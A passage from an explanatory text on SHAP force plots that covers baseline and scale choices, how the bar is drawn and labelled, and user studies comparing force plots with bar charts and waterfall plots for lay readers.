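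The objection is more serious for more flexible models. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the cases that the marginal rule creates from two correlated features. Many lie where there was little or no training data, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations that its training did not constrain. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP makes it look fair.

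Conditional averages are hard to estimate. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data will have exactly that height, and even fewer will also match on several other features. Programs therefore accept approximate matches, assume the data follow a convenient distribution, or train a second model to estimate the averages. Each method can introduce errors, and the correct averages are known only for artificial data.

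When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional averages but suggested marginal ones as a practical approximation. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule by default. Tree SHAP has an "interventional" version that also uses the marginal rule and a "path-dependent" version that approximates the conditional one, so a plot labelled only "Tree SHAP" doesn't show which rule was used.

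The marginal rule is the better default for a plot that explains a lender's or a website's model to the person concerned. Sarpong and Commey recommend it for tabular data in general, with a discussion of the conditional version where features are closely related by design. American lenders have a further reason to use it, since the CFPB requires the reasons they give to relate only to factors "actually scored", and a conditional contribution for an unused feature would not meet that requirement.

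Grouping closely related features avoids some of the trouble. If A and B count as one feature, that feature gets 10 under either rule. Sudjianto and Burakov group a person's credit limit, balance and utilization, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. They always replace the three together, so the model never receives contradictory values for them. However, the group's contribution doesn't show which of the three was the problem, and impossible combinations can still arise between groups.

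Two signs suggest that the rule for unknown features is wrong for the purpose. If a feature has a segment even though changing it alone never changes the prediction, whatever the other features' values, its contribution comes from correlation with those features. If two nearly identical features have large contributions in opposite directions, such as +40 and −30, the marginal rule may reflect how the model behaves on cases that do not occur.

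### Log-odds and probability

Many models that predict a probability do their adding on another scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, negative numbers to lower probabilities and positive numbers to higher ones. Equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Going from −2 to −1 raises it from 12% to 27%, an increase of 15 percentage points, while going from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%, an increase of 23 points. The changes are smaller farther from zero, and going from 4 to 5 adds only about 1 point.

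There is a good case for showing log-odds to developers. A logistic regression or a typical boosted-tree classifier adds its terms on this scale, so the contributions follow the model's own arithmetic. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting value. But a patient or borrower is likely to be familiar with a risk of 12% and to find the equivalent log-odds of −2 meaningless.

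The SHAP library's force plot has an option, link="logit", that according to the documentation converts the tick-mark labels from log-odds to probabilities. The mark at −2 is then labelled 0.12, the one at −1 is labelled 0.27 and the one at 0 is labelled 0.5. The contributions remain in log-odds and the segments keep their lengths, so a segment from −2 to −1 still looks as long as one from −1 to 0, although the first spans 15 percentage points on the new labels and the second spans 23.

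Those 15 and 23 points depend on the order of the segments, so they are not the two features' contributions. To get contributions in percentage points, the software has to average the model's probabilities from the start. Suppose the background is a single case with log-odds of −2, and each of two features adds 1. Whichever feature becomes known first raises the probability from 12% to 27%, and the other raises it from 27% to 50%. Averaged over both orders, each feature contributes 19 points. The features interact in probability, though not in log-odds, because the effect of one on the probability depends on whether the other is already known.

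The base value has a similar problem. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a model whose log-odds are 0 in half the cases and 4 in the other half. The average is 2, which the relabelled axis would show as 88%. But the probabilities are 50% and 98%, and their average is 74%. A caption that called the mark at 88% the "average risk" would overstate it by 14 percentage points, even though the software had worked as documented.

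Unevenly spaced probabilities on the axis are the clearest sign that a plot shows relabelled log-odds. Another sign is a contribution above 1 beside an axis that runs from 0 to 1, since no feature can add more than 100 percentage points. If the plot shows negative values for something described as a risk, it shows log-odds without any relabelling. If the reader is meant to think in percentages, recomputing the contributions from probabilities is safer than relabelling log-odds.

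### What to report beside a plot

Sarpong and Commey do not count it as a failure when contributions change with the baseline. In their view it becomes one when researchers leave the baseline out, or present their result as the only correct one. They propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use contributions of this kind, and fill it in for a credit model:

| Item to report | Their credit example |
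|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output it explains | Boosted trees, probability of default for one record |
| 2. Features, any grouping, and changes made for display | 14 columns of the credit dataset |
| 3. Baseline or background data | Training data, 1,000 reference samples |
| 4. Rule for unknown features | Marginal |
| 5. Method of calculation | Tree SHAP |
| 6. Mathematical properties that hold | Additivity, symmetry, consistency and others |
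| 7. Approximation and random error | None, exact calculation |
| 8. Whether contributions change when the model is randomised | They do |
| 9. A measure of accuracy or stability | An error measure of 0.012 under small random changes |
| 10. Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) |

Items 1 to 4 cover the choices that can change a plot's message, so they belong next to the plot, along with any strong correlation from item 10. The rest can go in technical documentation, except that a sampled estimate needs its margin of error wherever the plot appears. The checklist is a proposal for researchers, and its own example is incomplete. Item 2 covers any change made for display, but the example mentions only the columns. A reader who saw probabilities on the axis could not tell whether the contributions were in percentage points or relabelled log-odds.

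The example also names the background data but omits the question they help answer. For the applicant who earns 40 thousand, a note beside the plot would give the −30 for income a definite meaning. It would state that the plot compares the applicant's score with the average score of approved applicants, that the contributions are in score points, and that the software filled in unknown features from approved applicants' records without matching those records to the applicant's known features.

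## Drawing and reading the force plot

Once the baseline, the background data and the scale are settled, drawing the homeowner's plot requires five numbers: the base value of 200, the contributions of +45, +20 and −15, and the prediction of 250. The drawing starts from the prediction.

### Building the bar

The software marks 250 on a horizontal axis and places the red segments to its left, largest first. The floor area segment runs from 250 back to 205, and the garden segment from 205 back to 185. The blue segments go to the right of 250, again largest first. This house has only one, road noise, which runs from 250 to 265. Finally, the software adds a small mark at 200 labeled "base value".

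```
            base value                              prediction
185         200 205                                 250         265
            |                                       |
|>>> garden >>>>|>>>>>>>>>>> floor area >>>>>>>>>>>>|<road noise|
```

The code of shapiq, a Python library whose force plot was adapted from SHAP's, follows these steps, as does SHAP's code for drawing a force plot above a piece of text.

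The base value mark, at 200, falls inside the garden segment and divides it into pieces of 15 and 5. This split depends only on which segment happens to cover 200 and has nothing to do with the garden.

The left end of the bar, 185, is the baseline plus the negative contributions (200 − 15), and the right end, 265, is the baseline plus the positive ones (200 + 65). The red to the left of the base value mark is therefore as long as all the blue together, here 15. The blue cancels this part of the red, and the remaining 50 of red lies between the baseline and the prediction.

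When a prediction is below the baseline, the base value mark falls within the blue. For example, if road noise contributed −90 instead of −15, the prediction would be 175, red would run from 110 to 175, and blue would run from 175 to 265.

### Why the bar doesn't start at the baseline

Lundberg and Lee's 2016 description, in which the segments push the output from the base value to the prediction, gets the arithmetic right but does not match where the segments are in the plot. If the red contributions pushed first, the output would rise from the base value of 200 to 265, and the blue one would then bring it back to 250. Red would cover 200 to 265, but in the plot it covers 185 to 250. If blue pushed first, the output would fall to 185 and then rise to 250. Red would be in the right place, but blue would cover 185 to 200 instead of 250 to 265.

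The description of features pushing the prediction away from the baseline fits the drawing only when all the contributions have the same sign, because the bar then runs from the baseline to the prediction. When the signs are mixed, no order of pushes puts both colours where the plot has them.

The plot is easier to read as two groups of arrows that meet head-on. The red arrowheads point right, the blue ones point left, and they touch at 250. The analogy with physical force is limited, because a push of 65 against a push of 15 would move the meeting point.

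### What each part means

A segment's length shows the size of the contribution, so floor area's segment is three times as long as road noise's. A segment's position has no such meaning. For example, the border at 205 is not the price of the house without its floor area, or of any other house.

Red features raise the prediction and blue features lower it. Red can be good news, as when it raises the predicted price of a house for its seller, or bad news, as when it raises a patient's predicted risk. Collaris and colleagues object that using red for positive and blue for negative reverses the usual palettes from ColorBrewer, a standard collection of colour schemes, and may cause mistakes. Developers can easily change the colours. SHAP's *Force Plot Colors* lists eight ready-made pairs, and the function also accepts any two colours, with the positive one first.

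A feature's side of the meeting point matches its colour but conflicts with the number line. Features that raise the price lie on the left, over the lower numbers, and the feature that lowers it lies on the right, over the higher ones. In shapiq's version, the word "higher" appears in red to the left of 250, and "lower" in blue to the right. The words refer to the direction of the push, but a newcomer could easily take them as labels for the two ends of the axis. Collaris and colleagues note that other charts put positive contributions on the right. They suggest replacing the metaphor of pushing with pulling, so that the force plot could do the same.

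Within each colour, the segments are ordered only by size, not by when the model used each feature. Floor area is next to the meeting point because it has the largest positive contribution.

The axis is in the units of the prediction, here thousands, and it usually doesn't start at zero. The length of the whole bar is the sum of the contributions with their signs ignored (45 + 20 + 15 = 80), not the price, so a cheaper house could have a longer bar.

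The feature labels can also mislead readers. They can include the feature's value, so the homeowner might see "floor area = 140" under the longest segment. The 140 is the size of her house in square metres, not the contribution of 45, which may not appear anywhere. The static plot in shapiq shows no contributions. SHAP's version for text shows a contribution only when the reader moves the mouse over its segment, so it is missing from a printed copy.

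Someone who has only the picture can recover the sum in five steps:

1. Find the bold number where red meets blue. This is the prediction, 250.
2. Find the mark labelled "base value", 200.
3. Measure each red segment from one border to the other, starting at the meeting point: 250 − 205 = 45 for floor area and 205 − 185 = 20 for the garden.
4. Measure the blue segment in the same way: 265 − 250 = 15 for road noise.
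5. Start from the base value, add the red lengths and subtract the blue one: 200 + 45 + 20 − 15 = 250.

Readers are most likely to make a mistake in the third step, by measuring from the base value because it is a natural place to start. The garden then seems to contribute only 5, the part of its segment between 200 and 205. Axis marks also rarely fall exactly on 185 or 205, so in practice readers have to estimate the lengths.

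The baseline and contributions always add up to the bold number, because both programs calculate it that way instead of taking it from the model. If a developer entered a base value of 0 by mistake, the plot would still look normal but would end at 50. Comparing the bold number with the model's actual prediction would reveal the error.

### Which features get a name

In a plot with thirty features, many segments would be too narrow for a label, so the software leaves some unnamed. According to SHAP's documentation, a feature gets a label only if its contribution is more than 5% of the sum of all contributions, ignoring signs. For the house, the sum is 80, so the threshold is 4, and all three features exceed it.

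Suppose the model also used the age of the house, with a contribution of +3. The sum would rise to 83 and the threshold to 4.15, so the plot would show a red segment for age but not label it. Age would still count towards the prediction. The homeowner would see a short red segment at the left end but could not tell which feature it belonged to.

The rule also limits a plot with the default setting to at most 19 labels, however many features the model uses, because no more than 19 features can each account for more than 5% of a total. If 20 features contributed equally, each would account for exactly 5% and none would get a label. A model that spreads its weight over many features can therefore produce a long bar with hardly any labels.

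Developers can change the threshold with the *contribution_threshold* setting, but its effect varies between programs. shapiq measures the total between the ends of the segments, which leaves out the largest contribution of each colour. For the original house, that total is 20 instead of 80 and the threshold is 1 instead of 4, so shapiq would label the age of the house where SHAP's documented rule would not. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a March 2024 correction to how the threshold treated negative contributions, so in plots from older versions, a missing blue label may not mean that the contribution was small.

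### Crowding

In shapiq's version, the feature names start at the meeting point and run outwards in both directions. If a name is wider than its segment, the next name starts further out, and a bent line connects it to its segment. After a few long names, a name can be some distance from its segment. If the names run past the edge of the plot, the program extends the axis, which makes all the segments shorter.

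SHAP can rotate the labels, and raising the threshold for showing them removes some, but neither helps much on a small screen. The static plot is 20 inches wide by default, so on a phone less than three inches across, its text would shrink to about a seventh of the intended size.

An older SHAP documentation page shows how severe this problem can get, using a model that predicts crime in American communities from 101 features. According to the page, the force plot's horizontal format can't show all the significant features clearly, and a decision plot works better. A decision plot gives each feature its own row and draws the prediction as a line from the baseline at the bottom to the final value at the top. Adding features makes the chart taller but doesn't crowd their names together.

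### The scale adjusts itself

Every force plot fills about the same width, whatever the size of the contributions. SHAP's code for text extends the axis past each end of the bar by a tenth of the bar's length. The homeowner's bar runs from 185 to 265, so the axis runs from 177 to 273 and the bar takes up five sixths of it.

A second house has contributions a tenth as large: +4.5 for floor area, +2 for the garden and −1.5 for road noise. Its prediction is 205, its bar runs from 198.5 to 206.5, and its axis runs from 197.7 to 207.3. The bar again takes up five sixths of the width, and the segments and base value mark are in the same places. The two plots differ only in their numbers, although one prediction is 50 above the average and the other only 5. Someone who compares them by eye will conclude that road noise matters equally in both.

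SHAP's force plot function has no setting for the limits of the axis, so a developer can't use it to put two separate plots on the same scale. The decision plot does accept fixed limits, and its documentation recommends reusing them for plots meant to be compared. When SHAP's code for text draws several explanations at once, it also uses one set of limits wide enough for all of them. On the first house's axis, the second house's bar would correctly appear a tenth as long.

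### The same numbers as a bar chart and a waterfall plot

SHAP can also draw the three contributions as an ordinary bar chart or as a waterfall plot. The differences are easiest to see from where each number ends up:

| | Force plot | Waterfall plot | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, +45 | 205 to 250 | 205 to 250 | 0 to 45 |
| Garden, +20 | 185 to 205 | 185 to 205 | 0 to 20 |
| Road noise, −15 | 250 to 265 | 200 down to 185 | 0 to −15 |
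| Baseline, 200 | Mark inside the garden segment | Starting point, at the bottom | Not shown |
| Prediction, 250 | Where red meets blue | End point, at the top | Not shown |

The bar chart gives each feature its own row and starts every bar at zero, so the homeowner can rank the bars at a glance. In the force plot, the garden and road noise are at opposite ends with floor area between them, and she has to look carefully to see that the segment for 20 is longer than the one for 15. SHAP sorts the bar chart's rows by size regardless of sign and shows ten by default. Its *bar plot* puts the feature's value in grey beside its name, which makes it harder to confuse with the contribution. But the bar chart doesn't show 200 or 250. She could work out that the contributions add up to 50, but without a caption she would not know what the 50 is added to.

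SHAP's *waterfall plot* also has one row per feature, but each bar starts where the one below it ended, beginning from the baseline at the bottom. For the house, road noise takes the total from 200 down to 185, the garden takes it up to 205, and floor area takes it to 250. The red bars cover the same stretches of the axis as in the force plot. Only the road noise bar has moved, and this is enough to produce the continuous path from baseline to prediction described in 2016.

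In shapiq's adaptation of SHAP's code, the waterfall plot also prints each signed contribution on or beside its bar, so readers don't have to estimate it from the bar's length. When a model has more features than the chart has rows, SHAP combines the features with the smallest contributions in a single row at the bottom. Twelve features, for example, become nine separate rows and one for "3 other features". This row omits the features' names, as the force plot does, but shows their combined contribution, which can be close to zero if the three partly cancel out.

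The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, which Collaris and colleagues consider unusual for a chart and possibly counterintuitive. A homeowner who starts at the top sees the prediction first and works backwards. The baseline is labelled "E[f(X)]", mathematical notation for the average output, whereas the force plot uses the plainer "base value".

SHAP sorts the steps by magnitude, but they also look like a process in which the model handled the noise first, then the garden and then the size. Each contribution is an average over all possible orders, so adding the contributions in one order doesn't give the model's average prediction at each step. The chart reaches 185 after road noise and 205 after the garden, but the model's average prediction is 190 when only the noise is known and 200 when both the noise and the garden are known.

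The force plot has two advantages over the waterfall plot and the bar chart. It takes up a single line, so it fits beside a price in a table or on a web page. It also groups everything that raises the prediction in one block and everything that lowers it in another, so the reader can see the balance of 65 against 15 at once. This suits a reader who wants to know whether a prediction comes from a few one-sided contributions or from large ones that nearly cancel. The other two plots are easier to use for someone who wants to know what each feature contributed, and Collaris and colleagues found lower scores with the force plot than with either of them.

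### Many force plots side by side

SHAP's function draws a stacked force plot, like the one Lundberg and Lee made for their census model, when it is given the contributions for many cases instead of one. Each case's bar becomes a thin vertical column, and the prediction axis runs up the side. The homeowner's column would be red from 185 to 250 and blue from 250 to 265, and the border between the colours would rise and fall with the predictions from house to house. All the columns share one axis, so the second house, with contributions a tenth as large, now looks different from hers. If the columns are ordered by similarity, cases that the model treats alike form visible blocks. But the columns are too narrow for labels, so a printed copy shows how strongly the features push each prediction up or down but not which features they are. The stacked plot is therefore mainly useful to a developer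 exploring a model on a screen, while a homeowner asking about her own price would have to find one column among hundreds.

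## Testing whether lay readers can extract what the plot shows

Two research teams showed force plots to hundreds of people recruited online and asked what the plots show. In one experiment, readers of the force plot made clearly more mistakes than readers of a bar chart, but in the other the difference was small. The teams asked different questions, which probably explains much of why their results differ.

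### Nine questions about a house price

Collaris and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on Boston house prices from the 1970s, using 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the local tax rate. They picked two houses at random and drew the feature contributions for each as a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot, closely following the SHAP library's designs.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of the 267 who passed the attention checks. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three charts, one for each house, in random order. They first read a description of the 12 features, but the paper doesn't mention any instruction in reading the charts, which the homeowner looking at her bar on a website doesn't get either.

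Participants answered nine questions about each chart:

- Two asked for a ranking: which feature contributed most to the predicted price, and which was among the three most (or least) important.
- Four asked about direction. Participants had to pick out features with a positive or negative impact, and identify, for example, the second most important positive contributor. They also had to choose the features that would raise the price if the model ignored them, and say what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased.
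- Three asked about additivity: the combined effect of two features, the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount, and a combination from four listed features that would do the same.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, so their results are in log-odds of a correct answer. On the ranking questions, the coefficient for the force plot was −0.74 compared with the bar chart. For a participant of average ability, this means about 77% correct answers with the force plot and 87% with the bar chart. The other coefficients convert in the same way:

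| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The finding that participants ranked less accurately with the force plot is fairly reliable. Given the standard error, their true accuracy with it probably lies between 69% and 83%. They also took longer to answer the ranking questions with the force plot, so rushing doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

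A likely reason is that a bar chart puts the answer to a ranking question in its top rows, while force plot readers have to compare lengths on both sides of the meeting point. With 12 features, SHAP's labelling rule may also have left some short segments unnamed, which would make the least important features hard to identify. The force plot did no worse than the bar chart on direction questions, which depend more on colour.

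On additivity, the nine-point gap between the force plot and the bar chart is less certain, because the paper does not test it separately. The near-tie between the bar chart and the waterfall plot is more surprising, since a waterfall plot is designed to show how contributions add up. Its advantage on additivity in the table is not statistically significant. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading the extra information cancelled out its benefit. Participants may also have answered without adding contributions. Someone asked to find features that push the price above a certain amount can often succeed by ticking the largest positive ones, which all three charts show.

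Across all nine questions, the force plot lowered the share of correct answers by about six percentage points, or roughly half a question per person. Participants also rated it as less informative than the bar chart. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the drop occurred because people found the plot less informative. But participants gave these ratings after answering the questions, so some may have rated the plot poorly because they had struggled with it.

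### Seeing another chart first

According to Collaris and colleagues, the force plot's deficit disappeared when it was the second chart a participant saw. The regression supports this for additivity. Assuming it codes the two positions as −0.5 and +0.5, the estimated share of correct answers was about 34% for force plot readers and 52% for bar chart readers when the chart came first, and 46% for both when it came second. The gap closed partly because bar chart readers did worse.

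The gap did not close on the ranking questions. The same calculation gives 74% for force plots against 82% for bar charts in first position, and 80% against 92% in second. These estimates are imprecise because splitting the data by position leaves fewer answers behind each percentage, but they give no reason to think that one round of practice makes ranking with a force plot as easy as with a bar chart.

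Participants who saw a force plot second had already answered the same nine questions with a bar chart or a waterfall plot. They knew what kind of information to look for, and perhaps that each feature's contribution had a size and a sign. People who see a force plot beside a price or a medical risk usually haven't had this practice, so the results from participants who saw the force plot first are a better guide to how well they would understand it.

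### Changing the design

Some of the force plot's conventions looked like obvious causes of error, so Collaris and colleagues ran a second experiment with 279 new participants. They moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, ran the waterfall plot from top to bottom, and kept everything else the same. Neither redesign brought a notable improvement.

The gap between the force plot and the bar chart looked smaller this time, mainly because participants did worse with the bar chart. On ranking questions, the new participants' log-odds of a correct answer were 0.46 lower than the first group's with the bar chart and 0.03 higher with the force plot. The paper describes no change to the bar chart, so the new group may have been weaker at ranking. If so, the redesign could have helped force plot readers match the first group.

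The estimated benefit was 0.49, enough to remove about two thirds of the original deficit of 0.74, but it was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful improvement, and the paper's conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse" is somewhat too strong. The evidence for the recommendation to avoid force plots comes mostly from the first experiment.

### The small role of skills

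In Collaris and colleagues' first experiment, neither familiarity with charts nor knowledge of AI noticeably affected the number of correct answers, although the researchers had expected experienced readers to benefit more from the complex charts. With both experiments combined, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. People with higher "cognitive skills" did somewhat better on additivity with the bar chart, but not with the waterfall plot.

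The paper concludes from this that its recommendations apply to everyone, whatever their skills. The evidence for that is weaker than the sample of 546 suggests, because the study measured skills only by self-report. For cognitive skills, participants reported whether they liked hard thinking, for instance whether they preferred complex problems to simple ones. For visual familiarity, they reported how often they made graphs or tables. Someone who enjoys hard problems may still misread a chart, so a short chart-reading test might have predicted the scores better.

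The sample also left out people without a degree. If education helps people read unfamiliar charts, the general public would score lower than these participants on all three charts.

### Why the direction scores are so low

Much of the low score on direction (44%) comes from one question, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. Of all participants, 91% answered that it would rise or fall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing among the four options. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a contribution describes the effect of the feature's current value, not the effect of changing it. The score therefore does not necessarily mean that most readers could not tell which features raised the price.

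Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime lowers house prices. If so, the 91% includes people who ignored the chart as well as people who misread it.

At most 9% of participants can have answered this question correctly. If the average over the four direction questions was 44%, the other three must have averaged at least 56%. The format lowered those scores too, because on two of the three, participants had to tick every correct feature, and one wrong tick made the whole answer wrong. None of the four questions simply asked whether a named feature raised or lowered the price.

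A question that nearly everyone gets wrong also can't show differences between charts, so this one could have hidden that force plot readers were slightly worse at judging direction. The researchers repeated their analysis without it and without the question about the smallest set of features, which had a similar problem. That question had 12 tick boxes, and many participants apparently overlooked the word "minimal". If extra features had not counted as mistakes, 52% would have answered correctly. Leaving out both questions didn't substantially change the main findings, so the comparison between charts is more reliable than the percentages.

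Some of the questions also treat contributions as if the model added them one at a time. Suppose the homeowner were asked whether floor area alone would put her price above 242. Adding its contribution of 45 to the baseline of 200 gives 245, so the expected answer would presumably be yes. But the model's average prediction when only her floor area is known is 240. She could read the plot correctly and get credit for an answer that is wrong about the model. Collaris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested understanding of the contributions as a stand-in for understanding of the model.

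Their other main reservation is that participants may have been more used to charts with one row per feature than to a single horizontal bar. The experiment can't separate the effect of this layout from that of the pushing arrows. This matters for explaining the deficit, but less for choosing a chart, since a force plot with one row per feature would almost be a different chart. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond house prices, which most people already have opinions about.

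### A loan model that favoured men

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (December 2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues used loan recommendations from a model they knew was unfair. The model was again a collection of boosted trees, trained on US census data, and it recommended approving or refusing a loan based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In test data, it recommended loans for 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

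For the first part of the study, 438 people from Prolific each saw one of six kinds of chart, about 73 people per chart. The survey opened with a tutorial that used a model for deciding whether to wear a coat. Participants then worked through seven loan cases: three with a man, three with a woman, and one that showed a man and a woman side by side. Those two were identical except for sex, and only one got the loan. About three quarters of the whole project's 818 participants described themselves as beginners in machine learning or said they knew nothing about it.

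For each case, participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. The comprehension score is the total number of correct responses. Participants also answered questions about whether the model was fair and whether they trusted it, which gave two further totals. The averages were:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
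|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (two-sided bar chart) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

LIME ranked first because of how its chart was drawn, not how LIME calculates contributions. Kaufman and colleagues used the same contributions for all the charts, in SHAP's order, so that only the presentation would differ. LIME's chart included a separate bar for the predicted probabilities and a coloured table of the features, which participants singled out as helpful.

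Readers understood the first four charts much better than the last two, ceteris-paribus profiles and Anchors. The first four show how much each feature contributed and in which direction. Ceteris-paribus profiles are line graphs of how the prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed, so readers had to work out each feature's importance from the shape of its line. Anchors gives rules under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. Both charts are meant for questions other than the three in the survey, so their low scores are partly due to the test. The researchers make this point about the profiles.

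Among the charts that show contributions, the force plot scored 1.0 point lower than the waterfall plot and 2.5 points lower than LIME. The paper reports no direct statistical test of the force plot against the waterfall plot. It also doesn't give a maximum score, so 38.7 can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

### Why better understanding went with less trust

The force plot had the highest perceived bias and the lowest trust of the six charts. The model was biased, so a reader who noticed had good reason to distrust it, and these results don't necessarily mean the plot worked badly.

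Across all the charts, people with higher comprehension scores tended to trust the model less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. The researchers tested whether perceived bias explained this by fitting a mediation model, which splits the relation between two measurements into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. The remaining direct link, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from zero. People who understood the charts were apparently more likely to see that the model treated men and women differently, and trusted it less for that reason.

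This account fits the overall pattern but does not explain the force plot's result. Force plot readers scored slightly lower on comprehension than waterfall readers, so by these figures they should have perceived slightly less bias, but they perceived 2.4 points more. Each point of perceived bias went with a 2.35-point drop in trust, so that difference predicts a loss of 5.6 points of trust, close to the actual gap of 6.2. Perceived bias can therefore account statistically for the low trust, but something other than comprehension must have raised the perceived bias, unless the difference between the two groups is due to chance.

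Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the force plot's horizontal bar may have lowered trust. Trust may instead have fallen because a segment labelled with the applicant's sex is hard to overlook in a short bar with only five segments. Participants saw force plots only for the unfair model, so we can't tell whether the plots help people detect bias or make any model look suspicious.

Participants' expectations about their own loan decision affected trust and perceived bias much more than the chart did. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher, and perceived bias 0.98 lower, when participants thought the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them, although the model was equally unfair throughout. A rejected borrower is unlikely to start with such a favourable view of the model.

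### Three controlled follow-ups

A correlation between comprehension and trust could have many causes, so the team ran three more experiments with another 380 people. Each experiment compared two versions of a survey that differed in one respect. The effects below are in standard deviations.

The first used the ceteris-paribus profiles, whose readers had trouble working out what mattered. The new version showed the feature's contribution as a number when the reader moved the mouse over a graph. Comprehension rose by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26.

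The second experiment compared two models using the same chart, which combined LIME's probability bar and table with a purple and green bar like the force plot's. One group saw explanations of the unfair model, and the other saw explanations of a model constrained to approve loans at similar rates for men and women and for younger and older people. The fair model was nearly as accurate (79% against 81%). Participants who saw its explanations perceived less bias, by 0.33, and trusted the model more, by 0.44. Some still considered it discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

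The third experiment used the unfair model again and varied only the chart's design. One version of the combined chart had extra line graphs that appeared on mouseover, and the other was as simple as possible, with no axes. Perceived bias was 0.27 lower and trust 0.20 higher with the more complicated version, but comprehension hardly differed.

The second and third experiments together are good evidence that people's trust depends on how fair a model actually is and on chart features unrelated to fairness. The first experiment is weaker evidence that comprehension itself causes the loss of trust, because adding the numbers made the charts easier to understand but also put a number next to the applicant's sex, which could have drawn attention to the bias directly.

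The reported certainty is probably also too high. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for several of these effects, but a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would not normally produce a p-value that low with about 75 people per version. The tests may have treated each person's answers to the seven cases as independent, which would make the sample seem larger than it is. The directions of the effects are still plausible and agree with the results of the first part of the study.

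None of the follow-ups compared the standard force plot with another chart, so they don't explain its low trust score either.

### Red, blue and the base value

Kaufman and colleagues also asked which parts of the charts had helped. Participants liked colour-coding, bars and printed contributions, and made less use of numbered axes. This points to a drawback of the force plot, which often leaves out the printed contributions.

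For both SHAP charts, participants complained that red for positive and blue for negative was counterintuitive. In a loan plot, red segments push the application towards approval, while many people associate red with refusal. The paper describes this finding as anecdotal and doesn't say how many participants complained. The researchers chose purple and green for their own chart in response, but both versions in each comparison used the new colours, so the comparisons don't show whether red and blue affect how many mistakes readers make.

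Very few participants found base values useful, but none of the three comprehension questions required them. Participants could tell whether the model would approve the loan from the prediction, the most influential feature from the longest segment, and the direction of each feature's effect from the colours. The finding therefore does not necessarily mean that they failed to understand what the base value was for.

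Collaris and colleagues asked questions that involved adding contributions to reach a given price, but neither team asked participants what the base value meant, so it is unknown how many readers would recognise the homeowner's 200 as the model's average prediction. Some might take it for the price of a basic house or the lowest reasonable offer.

### Feeling sure and being right

Participants in the loan study also said how well they thought they had understood the model. Their answers correlated only loosely with their scores (0.33). Smaller studies of SHAP's charts had already found signs that people misjudge their own understanding. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 20 people answered questions about two cases. Fifteen found the first case harder, but none of those fifteen answered the second case's questions correctly, including one who described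 the second case as clear.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values* (Moreira Cunha and Barbosa, 2024) tested people in Brazil who had a background in mathematics or statistics and already knew something about machine learning. A later dissertation, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025), gives the details. The study had only 11 valid responses. Participants saw a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a beeswarm plot (which shows the contributions for many cases as dots), but no force plot.

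Participants had to classify patients with an unknown disease. The data came from real diabetes tests, but the questionnaire attributed them to extraterrestrials so that medical knowledge would not help. Participants classified 50% of the cases correctly without an explanation, 59% with a chart, and 9% with a chart and a text explaining it. The text is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because two of the four cases in the last round were ones that nobody got right, and the researchers concluded that they had chosen cases that were too difficult.

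Waterfall readers were the most confident overall and had the lowest success rate, at 25%, compared with 40.6% for bar chart readers. With so few people, none of the differences between charts was significant. Some participants said they were unsure whether to give the correct diagnosis or the one they expected from the model.

A person can see from a chart which features contributed most to one prediction and still have little idea how the model would classify a new patient. Cunha found this in a second study with 15 people, using charts that visualisation researchers had designed for the purpose. Correct predictions rose only from 23% to 28% with the charts, and even the researchers who had helped design them did badly. Such results are a poor measure of whether a chart is readable. The two large experiments avoided this problem by asking mainly about what the charts showed.

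### Why the two large experiments disagree

In the house-price experiment, the force plot's clearest disadvantage was on ranking, and it had none on direction. The loan study's comprehension score came mostly from direction. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 27.8 came from the question about which features pushed towards yes or no, 7.7 from predicting the decision, and 5.7 from naming the most influential feature. The study included no questions about additivity.

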